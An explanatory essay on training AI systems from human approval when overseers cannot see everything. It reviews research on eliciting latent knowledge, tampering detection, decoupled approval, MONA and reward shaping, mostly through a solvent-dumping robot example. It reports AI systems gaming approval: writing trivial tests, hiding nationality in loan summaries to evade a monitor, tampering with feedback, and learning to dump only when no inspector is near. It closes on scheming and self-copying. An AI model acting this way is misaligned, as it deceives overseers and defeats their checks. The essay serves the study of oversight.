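Few overseers have time to learn everything relevant about every job, so a developer might try to train a model to predict how they would rate each job if they did. The workshop overseer would rate the drain −11 if they learned of the damage, and a model that has seen enough ratings might be able to predict this. But the people who gave those ratings lacked the information, and several accounts of what they want fit the ratings equally well.

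One first step is to account for what the human believed. Lang and Forré use the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. If the designers know that the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the approval as evidence that people like grasping, not that they like a hand in front of the camera.

### What the ratings leave open

Lang and colleagues worked out how much a learner could recover in this way if it had unlimited comparisons and knew the human's belief *B* exactly. Suppose again that some quick jobs are innocent because the drum is close by. The overseer thinks there is a 15% chance that a quick job ended in dumping, and gives every quick job a 6. If an innocent quick job is worth *a* to the overseer and one that ended in dumping is worth *b*, the learner knows only that 0.85*a* + 0.15*b* = 6, which is true for many pairs of values.

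| What the overseer might want | Innocent quick job (a) | Dumping (b) | Rating of a quick job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dumping (the truth) | 9 | −11 | 6 |
| No preference | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Dumping | 3 | 23 | 6 |

More ratings of quick jobs won't help, because they will all be 6. A robot trained on the last row would look for drains.

Theorem 5.2 in the paper describes this uncertainty in general. A return function G̃ fits all of the human's feedback exactly when

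G̃ = G + G′ + c

where G is the true return, c is a constant that doesn't affect any choice, and G′ is any member of a set called the *ambiguity*, written ker B ∩ im Γ. The first part, ker B, contains every change to the return that averages out to zero under the human's belief, whatever the human observes. Going from the first row of the table to the last takes 6 points from innocent jobs and adds 34 to dumping, and 0.85 × (−6) + 0.15 × 34 = 0. The other part, im Γ, contains every return that comes from giving each state a reward and adding up the rewards over a run. The symbol ∩ means that G′ has to belong to both sets.

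If the overseer never suspects dumping, b drops out of the equation and could be any number, so ratings of quick jobs contain no information about how bad the dumping is.

The restriction to im Γ can let the learner resolve an ambiguity when the same states also appear in runs that the human can identify. In the NumPy task, the silent log is ambiguous, but other runs reveal the value of installing Python and then stopping. If that value is set to zero, and the human gives a silent log 4.5 and thinks it 90% likely to mean success, then a success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5.

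In the CUDA task, a learner can fit the human's ratings and still wrongly prefer to hide errors. A successful installation is worth 11 and produces the same log whether or not the agent added the command that hides errors. If the human considers the two cases equally likely, the ratings fit just as well if a success is worth 21 with the command and 1 without it, because these also average 11. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and a hidden failure loses 1 point more than one logged openly. A learner that settled on 21 and 1 would expect 8 points from hiding errors and −1.5 from logging them openly, while the true values are 3 and 3.5.

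### A learner that knows what the human believes

Lang and colleagues tried this on the two installation tasks. They gave a learner the simulated human's exact belief and the exact probability that the human would choose each run in every pair, then computed the best policy for the learned rewards. They compared the result with standard RLHF in four settings where standard RLHF fails.

| Task | Human's belief | Standard RLHF | Learner that knows the belief | Is the second policy optimal? |
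|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 50% sure that a short log hides a failure | Hides failures | Hides failures | No |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | 90% sure that a short log hides a failure | Tries openly | Stops after the driver | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 90% sure that a silent log means success | Skips NumPy | Installs it with the default log | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 10% sure that a silent log means success | Uses the verbose log | Installs it with the default log | Yes |

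The learner found the optimal policy in three of the four settings. The researchers attribute its success on the CUDA task to luck, because the theory implies that the feedback there was also compatible with worse policies. Only the two NumPy results show the method working as intended.

These better policies also look worse to the human, so a developer using this method would have to trust its calculation over the ratings of the people it is meant to help.

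Nobody knows a real person's beliefs exactly, so it matters how much a mistake about them affects the result. If there is no ambiguity and the learner's version of B is off by at most a small amount ρ, Theorem 5.4 shows that the error in the inferred return is at most ρ times the size of the true return times a factor that depends on B. If this product is small, the learner's policy can't be much worse than the best one.

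That factor can be large, though. In the NumPy task, a human who is 90% sure that a silent log means success gives the log an approval of 4.5. If the learner estimates the human's confidence at 85%, it infers that success is worth 5.3 instead of 5. A human who is only 10% sure gives the log 0.5, and if the learner estimates that confidence at 5%, it infers 10. The learner misjudges the human's confidence by 5 percentage points in both cases, but the resulting error is much larger when the human assigns the possibility a low probability.

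Lang and Forré loosen the requirement to know B. They describe a person's beliefs in terms of features, such as clean water. The ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about everything they might observe cover enough combinations of these features. The designers' model of the person doesn't have to be exact, as long as it can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large pretrained AI model, but they haven't tried it.

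This is promising for the workshop, because an overseer who has seen solvent in an open well has already shown that they value that outcome at −20. A learner could apply that value to solvent under a drain, but only if it can detect the solvent.

### Getting the agent to say what it knows

The robot that poured the solvent down the drain usually has information about where it went. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train a model to report facts it has worked out but people can't see. In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence predicted to produce a video people like.

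People can't follow the more complicated plans. Such a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But the predictor couldn't predict that video correctly without representing the tampering in its calculations. The developers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers will be just as truthful in hard cases.

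Two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms, so it reports that the diamond is gone. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video, so it reports that the diamond is safe. They give identical answers in all the simple cases, and nothing in the labels favours the translator. If people got some labels wrong, the simulator would fit the labels better because it would reproduce the mistakes. In the workshop, the translator would report that the solvent is in the drain, and the simulator that it is in the drum.

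Christiano and colleagues considered collecting harder examples. One person could secretly tamper with the vault and record what really happened while others watched and were fooled. A reporter that copied the watchers would get answers wrong. But a reporter could still answer these examples correctly by imitating a much more careful person, who checks for every trick the tamperer might have thought of. That reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

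They also considered penalising complicated reporters, since a simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning and a translator doesn't. However, translation gets more complicated as the predictor's representation of the world becomes less like ours, so with a large enough predictor the simulator could be the simpler reporter. A penalty on computing time looked more promising, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But a simulator may be fast enough if the training cases are easy for a human to reason about.

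The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also describe the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could earn this reward without tracking the truth, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the explanations that a human would find possible.

### Sensors withheld from training

Another proposal is to install extra sensors and never train the predictor on their readings. The people labelling the reporter's answers would see these readings and might notice tampering that the ordinary camera missed. In the workshop, the extra sensor could be a flow meter in the drain.

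The objection is that the reporter may learn to simulate a human who has seen the extra readings too. If the AI system can infer that a flow meter exists, perhaps from the developers' purchase records, predicting that meter's readings as well isn't much harder than predicting the first sensor's. The reporter would then correctly reveal solvent poured into the metered drain but still give a false answer about solvent poured into a drain without a meter, so a robot seeking approval would have a reason to look for an unmetered drain.

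Developers could make the sensors harder to anticipate by using only training data from before they installed them and removing any record of their plans. But a system that knows a lot about people can still guess what sort of instrument the developers might use and, when in doubt, assume that it is there.

Developers could also place sensors at random, train a model to predict a sensor's readings from its description, and then apply the model to sensors they never built. The model would have been trained only on descriptions of real sensors, so it's unclear what it would predict for one that its input indicates doesn't exist. And if the system would have found and disabled such a sensor, the correct prediction may be the falsified reading.

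These objections all describe worst-case failures, and Christiano and colleagues rejected a method as soon as they found one plausible failure. They still thought it was worth having many independent sensors, though they didn't want to depend on them. For a cleaning robot that doesn't model its owner's purchases, a hidden flow meter may work well.

### Why correct labels aren't enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent robustly capable if it gets the highest possible training reward however its environment changes. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn the pattern behind them, every robustly capable agent reports what the evaluator would conclude. Even if the evaluator is always right in training, but would be wrong in some other situation, training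 may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

The theorem about perfect labels shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but not how likely training is to produce a dishonest agent. It also assumes that the training method doesn't favour any agent over others that perform equally well. Real training methods do favour some agents, for example by tending to find simpler solutions first, but nobody has shown that they favour honest ones.

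Friedl and colleagues also distinguish honesty from truth. An honest agent reports what it considers most probable, so a robot with a wrong map of the drains would honestly give the wrong answer.

### What detectors have achieved

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a version of the vault that researchers can run. Short programs add and remove objects from a list that starts with a diamond, and three measurements check whether the diamond is still there, based on shine, hardness and a printed description. Some programs fake the measurements, for instance by changing the print function so that it always displays "Diamond". The detector gets a trusted set of examples, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, where they may be wrong and which comes without the true answers.

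One technique uses cases in which the measurements disagree, because disagreement suggests that somebody tampered with only some of them. The researchers train a simple classifier to recognise such cases from the model's internal activity, then apply it to examples where every measurement looks good. In the workshop, this would mean learning from robots that topped up the drum with water but did nothing about the smell.

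This technique and others beat simple baselines on three of the team's four datasets, but didn't reach the accuracy of a detector trained on the true answers. On the fourth, a dataset of programs that pass all their tests but may be wrong, no technique helped much, and the simple baselines did better than the new methods. That is discouraging, because the researchers considered this dataset the closest to a problem that developers would soon face.

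More recent work has tried to extract specific facts. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. Later that year, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue, which often got it to reveal the secret.

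*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to report on information the model has. It also cites earlier experiments in which simple classifiers recovered correct answers from a model's internal activity even when its output was wrong. These results make it plausible that there is a truthful signal to translate. But in the secret-keeping experiments, the researchers planted the secret themselves, so they could check whether they had found it. The detector that failed on Wen's programs had also worked on planted examples.

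A monitor is harder to check when researchers haven't planted the specific problems it should detect. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the internal activity of three small language models. It gave higher probabilities of hacking for models trained on more examples of reward hacking. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for models trained on at least some such examples. However, the researchers used GPT-4o's judgements of the models' replies as the correct answers, so the score measures agreement with another evaluator, which might miss the same things a human would.

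Records from outside the agent can matter more than a cleverer reading of its behaviour. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a test where a language model judged whether agents had cheated on a task. The model saw the task, everything the agent saw and did, and the final result, but no records from the machine running the test. It was right 36.4% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, and missed 65% of the cheating. To settle such cases, people also looked at how the grading program worked and whether the attempted cheat had changed the score.

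### What would settle the choice

The most useful data are cases in which an ordinary overseer would be wrong and somebody else knows the truth. Suppose the robot uses the drain in 50 training jobs and someone inspects the drain after five of them, chosen at random. Those five jobs get −11 and the other 45 get 9. If the learner treats all the ratings alike, it predicts an average of (5 × (−11) + 45 × 9)/50 = 7 for the drain, the same as for the drum. It does much better if the ratings that followed an inspection are labeled, because it can then predict the inspected rating, −11, for all 50. For this to work, something in the robot's records or internal activity has to distinguish dumping from a job finished quickly without dumping.

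Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested a version in which no example comes from an ideal evaluator. They described the evaluator's weaknesses in each training prompt, and after training they asked the model to respond as if for an evaluator without those weaknesses. In one experiment, a model judged whether users had added two small numbers correctly, and more suggestible evaluators gave it more reward for agreeing with wrong answers. When the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions. In three of the nine training runs, the model kept the original model's tendency to agree.

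Not all the evaluators in this experiment were misleading. In half the range of suggestibility used for training, a correct answer still earned more than a false agreement, which gave the model a trend to extrapolate. There is no such trend if no overseer has ever suspected the drain. In a separate experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model only on politically slanted articles and then asked it for unbiased ones. It scored 64.8% for even-handedness with the descriptions and 49.8% without them, so the method recovered part of the drop from the 82.0% it had scored before this training.

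Inspected jobs rule out a model that imitates someone who sees only the floor, but not one that imitates the inspector. Where an inspection would miss the harm, the reports of a model that imitates the inspector will differ from those of a model that translates what it knows. For those cases, developers need an assumption about how training generalises, namely that a model which has learned to translate what it knows will keep doing so.

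Developers can test part of this assumption. They could train a reporter on inspected jobs involving one kind of drain, then check its answers on jobs involving pipes, bins or open ground, where the overseer was fooled but a later inspection found the solvent. A reporter that imitated the original inspector would fail wherever that inspector would have missed the solvent. If reporters kept passing as the hiding places became less familiar, developers would have some reason to believe the reporters' answers about places that nobody can inspect.

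## Does approving actions in advance remove the incentive?

If developers can't reliably train a model to predict informed approval, they can still change when the overseer gives ordinary approval. The workshop overseer has so far rated finished jobs, so the robot gains from making a job look better than it is. The robot could instead propose each action and have the overseer rate it before anything happens. The robot then couldn't improve an action's rating by using that action to deceive the overseer, because the overseer would already have rated it.

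### Judging a plan with the present judge

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) discusses this idea alongside an older answer to wireheading, which is when an agent takes control of whatever produces its reward. An agent that predicts its reward and acts to increase it has a reason to do this. Demski called this the "easy problem of wireheading", and designers can avoid it by having the agent judge possible futures with its current utility function (its way of scoring outcomes). If that function gives high scores to futures with clean floors, a plan to rewrite the function to always return the maximum gets a low score, because the plan doesn't clean any floors.

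The "hard problem" arises when the score is meant to reflect what a human wants, because somebody has to define how much the human likes a plan, and an agent can usually manipulate the result. Approval-directed agents, such as Christiano's Arthur, choose each action separately by how much the present overseer would approve of it, instead of planning to maximise approval over time. An overseer who has just been brainwashed might approve of the brainwashing, but the present overseer would reject the proposal.

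Demski saw two difficulties. One is whether designers can trust the agent's learned model of the human's judgement. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, explains why such a model is necessary. A person going about their day considers several plans a second, and useful AI systems would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations, far more than people could supply. The agent therefore has to consult a learned stand-in for the overseer, which may disagree with the real one. (Byrnes also suggests that people who take pride in their honesty carry a similar stand-in around with them.)

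Demski's essay describes how a system could learn the wrong concept of "building a bridge" from examples that people have labelled. The labels fit the intended meaning, but they fit "a situation that people labelled as bridge-building while training this system" at least as well. More examples won't help, because people have to label those too. Demski suggested asking people about imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling anything, but people would then need to understand the system's model of those worlds.

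The other difficulty is competing with systems that plan ahead, which Byrnes attributes to the overseer's limited competence and knowledge. If an AI system is inventing new nanotechnology and considers an experiment the overseer has never heard of, neither the overseer nor a perfect copy of the overseer can tell whether it is a good idea. This limits safety as well as performance, because an overseer who doesn't know where a drain leads has no reason to reject a proposal to use it.

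### Asking about one action while taking another

A robot that waited for a human to rate every proposal would be very slow. Decoupled approval, the method Uesato and colleagues developed, gives similar protection against tampering without the wait. Each training step works as follows:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, one to carry out (a) and one to ask about (k). They may happen to be the same.
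2. It carries out a, which may disturb the equipment that delivers ratings.
3. The overseer rates k. The agent receives this rating, d, including any error that the disturbance has added.
4. Training makes k more or less likely according to d, and leaves a alone.

In the version based on policy gradients, a standard way of adjusting a policy, the last step is

θ ← θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers that define the policy π, α is the size of the adjustment, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction of change in θ that makes k more likely in situation s.

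Suppose the workshop robot receives its ratings through a dial, and can tape the dial to make it read 10 points too high. The overseer rates cleaning at 7 and taping the dial at 0. If the robot learned from ratings of the action it had just taken, taping would score 0 + 10 = 10 and beat cleaning's 7. Under decoupled approval, taping the dial half the time adds an average of 5 points to the rating of whichever action the robot asks about. Cleaning then averages 12 and taping averages 5, so cleaning keeps its 7-point lead.

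Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering doesn't change the average update, assuming it adds the same amount to a rating whichever action the agent asks about. The agent draws the action it takes, a, independently of the action it asks about, k, so the added amount is unrelated to k. In the average update, that amount is multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s), which is zero because action probabilities must sum to one.

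The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The simulator stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
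| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, delivered without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough measure of how often agents disturb them by accident. Decoupled approval matched that rate. A second version of decoupled approval, based on Q-learning, reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

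The detector in the second row had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent. The agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered without being caught in 46% of episodes. Penalising the tampering an overseer notices can therefore teach an agent to tamper in ways the overseer doesn't notice, whereas decoupled approval doesn't depend on the overseer noticing tampering.

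Decoupled approval depends on accurate approval, which the workshop overseer can't give. In the experiment, approval came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards, so the simulated overseer knew nearly everything that mattered. In the workshop, decoupled approval would still train the robot to use the drain, because the overseer's ratings favour the drain even without tampering.

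The assumption about tampering also excludes what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the rating only when the agent asks about that same action. If the robot stuck a false "to treatment tank" sign above the drain, the sign would raise the rating for the drain but not for the drum. Much ordinary deception similarly makes one particular action look better.

### Rewarding one step at a time

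In the apple experiment, tampering fell from 78% to 18% before decoupling was added, which was most of the improvement. The agents trained on approval optimised only the rating of their next action, so they had no reason to look for the blocks, though they still tampered if they came across them while collecting apples. Farquhar and colleagues based MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") on this restriction to the next action's rating.

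Reward hacking can be single-step or multi-step. In single-step reward hacking, an agent gets a high reward for one undesired action. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent must combine at least two steps to get the high reward.

Suppose the workshop drain has a meter that detects solvent. The robot gets −11 if the meter records dumping, but it can disconnect the meter first. Disconnecting the meter looks pointless to the overseer, who rates it −1 and rates leaving it alone 0.

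| Plan | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the meter, use the drum | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Leave the meter, use the drain | 0 | −11 | −11 |
| Disconnect the meter, use the drum | −1 | 7 | 6 |
| Disconnect the meter, use the drain | −1 | 9 | 8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total, so the robot learns to disconnect the meter and use the drain. MONA trains each step only on that step's rating, so the robot leaves the meter alone, because 0 is more than −1, and then uses the drum, because 7 is more than −11. The overseer doesn't have to work out why anyone would disconnect the meter, as long as doing so looks slightly worse than leaving it alone.

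In general, MONA picks the action that maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards as well. MONA leaves them out, so any foresight the agent learns has to come from the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues state the effect as a theorem about incentives, in which an agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could increase its reward. When an ordinary agent acts, it has an incentive to control the current state, every later state and all the rewards that follow, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and the two parts of the current reward. The MONA agent therefore gains nothing by setting up a deception that would increase only later rewards, but it can still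 gain by misleading the person rating its current action.

The theorem describes what training rewards, but an agent can still behave badly for other reasons. It might have learned to deceive before this training began, or the first step of a hack might happen to look good on its own. The researchers consider finding a hack by accident much less dangerous than optimising for one.

### What happened in the experiments

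Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, using the same ratings for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem.

Ordinary training taught the model to make its own tests trivial. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less of the reward that researchers could observe during training, but did better on tests that neither model had seen.

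Filan asked David Lindner, who worked on MONA, why the MONA model didn't write easy tests too, since they were just as correct. Lindner thought the model rating the tests had probably favoured more thorough ones without being asked to. If easy tests had earned exactly the same rating, training would not have pushed the MONA model towards or away from them.

In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The model earned 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 point for an incorrect one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

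The ordinary model scored higher than that without alerting the monitor, because it hid applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. One summary described a Welsh woman's finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the new summary said she had "very little disposable income". The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions. This is the clearest evidence that MONA can prevent deception the overseer fails to detect.

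However, the monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid the information in the same way. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with a box and pushing in two boxes. MONA agents pushed in one box. An agent that initially always blocked the camera unlearned this under MONA about as quickly as a new agent learned the task. Agents blocked the camera more often when the researchers let them optimise over more steps.

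*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, published in March 2026, asks what happens when the approval itself comes from a learned model.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data released by the original team, so they don't independently replicate the experiment. The zero in the third row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because it comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. That agent mostly failed at the task, and an agent that can barely push a box has little opportunity to block a camera. Longer training might make it more competent or bring the hacking back.

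All three environments were simple, and the researchers designed them so that a multi-step hack would earn more reward. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to produce more realistic demonstrations, but when they started, language-model agents weren't good enough for this kind of training to work well.

### Approval that depends on results

Letting the overseer see how things turn out is an obvious way to improve its foresight, but it can bring back the hacking. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. They had a fixed copy of a model make a decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The model again learned to hack the reward, by writing summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to use nationality, even though the two had never trained together.

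In the workshop meter example, if the overseer rates the first step by the score it eventually leads to, disconnecting the meter gets credit for the 9 that follows. The rating then includes the future reward that MONA was supposed to leave out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens after the agent carries it out.

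They describe a range of options between these extremes. The most cautious overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive one predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it does next. The overseer could also consult a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. But traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary might correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the method was unfair.

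Filan described this failure in general terms. MONA works if the overseer doesn't foresee that a step will lead to a high score, or foresees both the score and the objectionable way the agent will get it. It fails if the overseer foresees the score but not the method. Lindner thought this combination would be rare, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market.

Delegation might make it more common. One of Filan's examples was an AI system that hands a goal to another optimiser, such as a program or a company. In the workshop, the robot might propose hiring a contractor who promises to remove all the solvent by Friday. The overseer correctly expects the solvent to be gone and approves, but cannot foresee that the contractor will pour it into a river.

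Relying on the overseer's foresight also limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a mistake and later considered it brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not have learned it, because the people approving its moves wouldn't have seen why it was good. Lindner was still optimistic because people can often recognise a good research proposal that they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

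### Why reward shaping can't supply the missing penalty

Farquhar and colleagues call their approval a kind of reward shaping, which means adding extra reward along the way to steer what an agent learns. Shaping can easily go wrong. If designers rewarded a cleaning robot for every litre of solvent it collected, the robot could get more reward by spilling the solvent and collecting it again.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

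F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. Collecting a litre of solvent might raise the potential by 1, but spilling it would lower the potential by 1, so the agent would gain nothing by repeatedly collecting and spilling it.

Adding F never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potentials the designer chooses. To see why, add up the shaping rewards over a run from s₀ to s_T, with each one discounted according to when it arrives. The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

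γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term disappears if the run goes on forever with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, or if the run ends in a state with a potential of zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in the same state.

The theorem applies to a Markov decision process, where what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and to an agent that maximises its total discounted reward. Ng and colleagues also showed that, under those conditions, this is the only kind of added reward that is safe when the designer knows nothing more about the environment. Any other kind can make a worse policy look optimal in some environment.

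This guarantee is useful only when the original reward leaves nothing out and the agent just needs help learning it. Suppose the workshop designer gives a potential of −20 to the state in which the solvent is in the drain, and 0 to every other state. With γ at 1, the robot loses 20 points when it pours the solvent and gets them back when the job ends.

| Where the solvent goes | Original reward | Shaping when the robot pours | Shaping when the job ends | Total |
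|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drum | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Drain | 9 | −20 | +20 | 9 |

The drain still scores 2 points higher. If a reward makes a harmful policy optimal, any shaping that preserves the reward's optimal policies will keep that policy optimal. The designer could cancel the refund, which would leave the drain at −11, but that would be an ordinary penalty, which the theorem doesn't cover. Only a designer who already knew about the damage would think to add it.

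MONA's approval can change the robot's choice, because a robot that optimises one step at a time doesn't take the later refund into account. If the overseer's approval subtracts 20 points for pouring solvent down the drain, the robot uses the drum, but the overseer still has to know enough to subtract those points.

### What the overseer still approves

In the original workshop, where the drain has no meter, advance approval helps if the proposal has to describe the action. The overseer then at least learns that the robot plans to use a drain, which they couldn't learn from seeing a clean floor. As before, an overseer who thinks a leak is more than 10% likely will prefer the drum. But the overseer learns nothing new if the robot proposes only to "dispose of the solvent", so the proposal has to be honest and specific.

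Advance approval also doesn't reveal an effect that the overseer can't foresee. An overseer who thinks a leak is only 5% likely still approves of the drain. If the drain does leak, the robot contaminates the well, even though nobody deceived the overseer or tampered with a rating.

Breaking the job into smaller steps doesn't solve this either. An overseer who believes the drain is safe will approve carrying the solvent to it, removing the cover and pouring. Shorter steps help when the danger comes from how the steps combine, as with the meter, but pouring out a can of solvent is already a small step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step safely smaller than one that could cause unacceptable harm, which requires some idea of what the harm might be.

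Lindner pointed out that RLHF, as developers usually apply it to chatbots, is already close to MONA because it optimises one response at a time. The models in Wen's study produced a single answer or program for each question, and still learned to win approval for wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, which is another single-step hack. They designed MONA for agents that take many steps between an instruction and a result, and so have more opportunity to disable a meter or block a camera. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect in practice, but this isn't true of a drain that looks safe to everyone who might check.

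The best evidence against the drain would be an outcome such as solvent in the neighbour's well, but under MONA, that outcome can't change the approval for the action that caused it. The overseer can still use the discovery when rating the next proposal to use a drain. This wouldn't give the robot a reason to interfere with inspections, because later ratings don't count towards the reward for its current step. The overseer could also pay for a survey of the pipes before rating anything, since Farquhar and colleagues allow entire research projects as a source of approval. A survey could protect even the first well, but only if someone thinks to ask where the drain goes.

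## Does an agent trained on approval come to want approval?

Decoupled approval and MONA change which behaviour earns a high rating, but they don't determine what the trained agent is trying to do. A robot that has used the drum on every job might care about clean water or only about its rating. Both motives lead it to use the drum while the drum earns a higher rating, but they will lead to different behaviour when it finds a drain that nobody checks. Researchers disagree about which motive to expect.

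### Following rules and getting caught

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. This covers nearly all the rewards researchers use, including the one in RLHF, where the reward model scores only the text the language model writes. Byrnes argues that under such a reward, punishing an agent for lying looks the same as punishing it for getting caught lying.

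No overseer catches every violation, so the agent will sometimes break a rule and earn a reward for it. Training therefore reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" more consistently than "follow the rules", because only the first policy fits the cases where the agent broke a rule and nobody noticed.

Suppose someone inspects the workshop drain after 20% of jobs, and always parks a van outside beforehand.

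| What the robot does | Rating on inspected jobs | Rating on other jobs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the drum | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Always uses the drain | −11 | 9 | 5 |
| Uses the drain only if there is no van | 7 | 9 | 8.6 |

Inspections are frequent enough to make constant dumping a poor strategy, but a robot that watches for the van does best. Even with an imperfect clue that lets it guess correctly 80% of the time, both when an inspection is coming and when one isn't, the robot averages about 7.6.

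Byrnes argues that learning systems readily pick up exceptions that affect their reward, so training may not favour the rule without the exception just because it is simpler. For example, a program can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

Overseers could also set traps, such as a tempting drain with a hidden camera, and punish the robot for using it. Byrnes recommends traps as a check, but doubts that they change what an agent wants. A prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes will still leave if a riot kills the guards and opens the gates. The failures taught him which escapes don't work, but didn't make him want to stay. Similarly, the robot may just learn to check whether it is being watched.

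Byrnes expects an agent's small evasions to grow, from failing to mention something trivial, to covering its tracks, and eventually to secretly copying itself onto the internet if it were sure of getting away with it. He calls this *scheming*, which means pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to do something the overseers would forbid.

That last step is the least secure, because the table shows which policy earns the most, but training may not find it. Byrnes concedes that reinforcement learning often misses the best policy. He is mainly concerned with a type of AI that nobody has built yet, which would learn from rewards and plan ahead much as people do. In 2025, he thought RLHF was too weak to produce scheming on this scale. He was less sure about training on problems with checkable answers, since models trained that way had already lied and cheated.

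One critic argued that training reinforces a secret attempt to gain power only if the attempt succeeds before the agent is rewarded, and agents are currently rewarded soon after they act. Byrnes answered that an agent with foresight can make plans that extend far beyond any reward it has received, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. This answer works for agents that plan like people, so the disagreement is largely about whether developers will build such agents.

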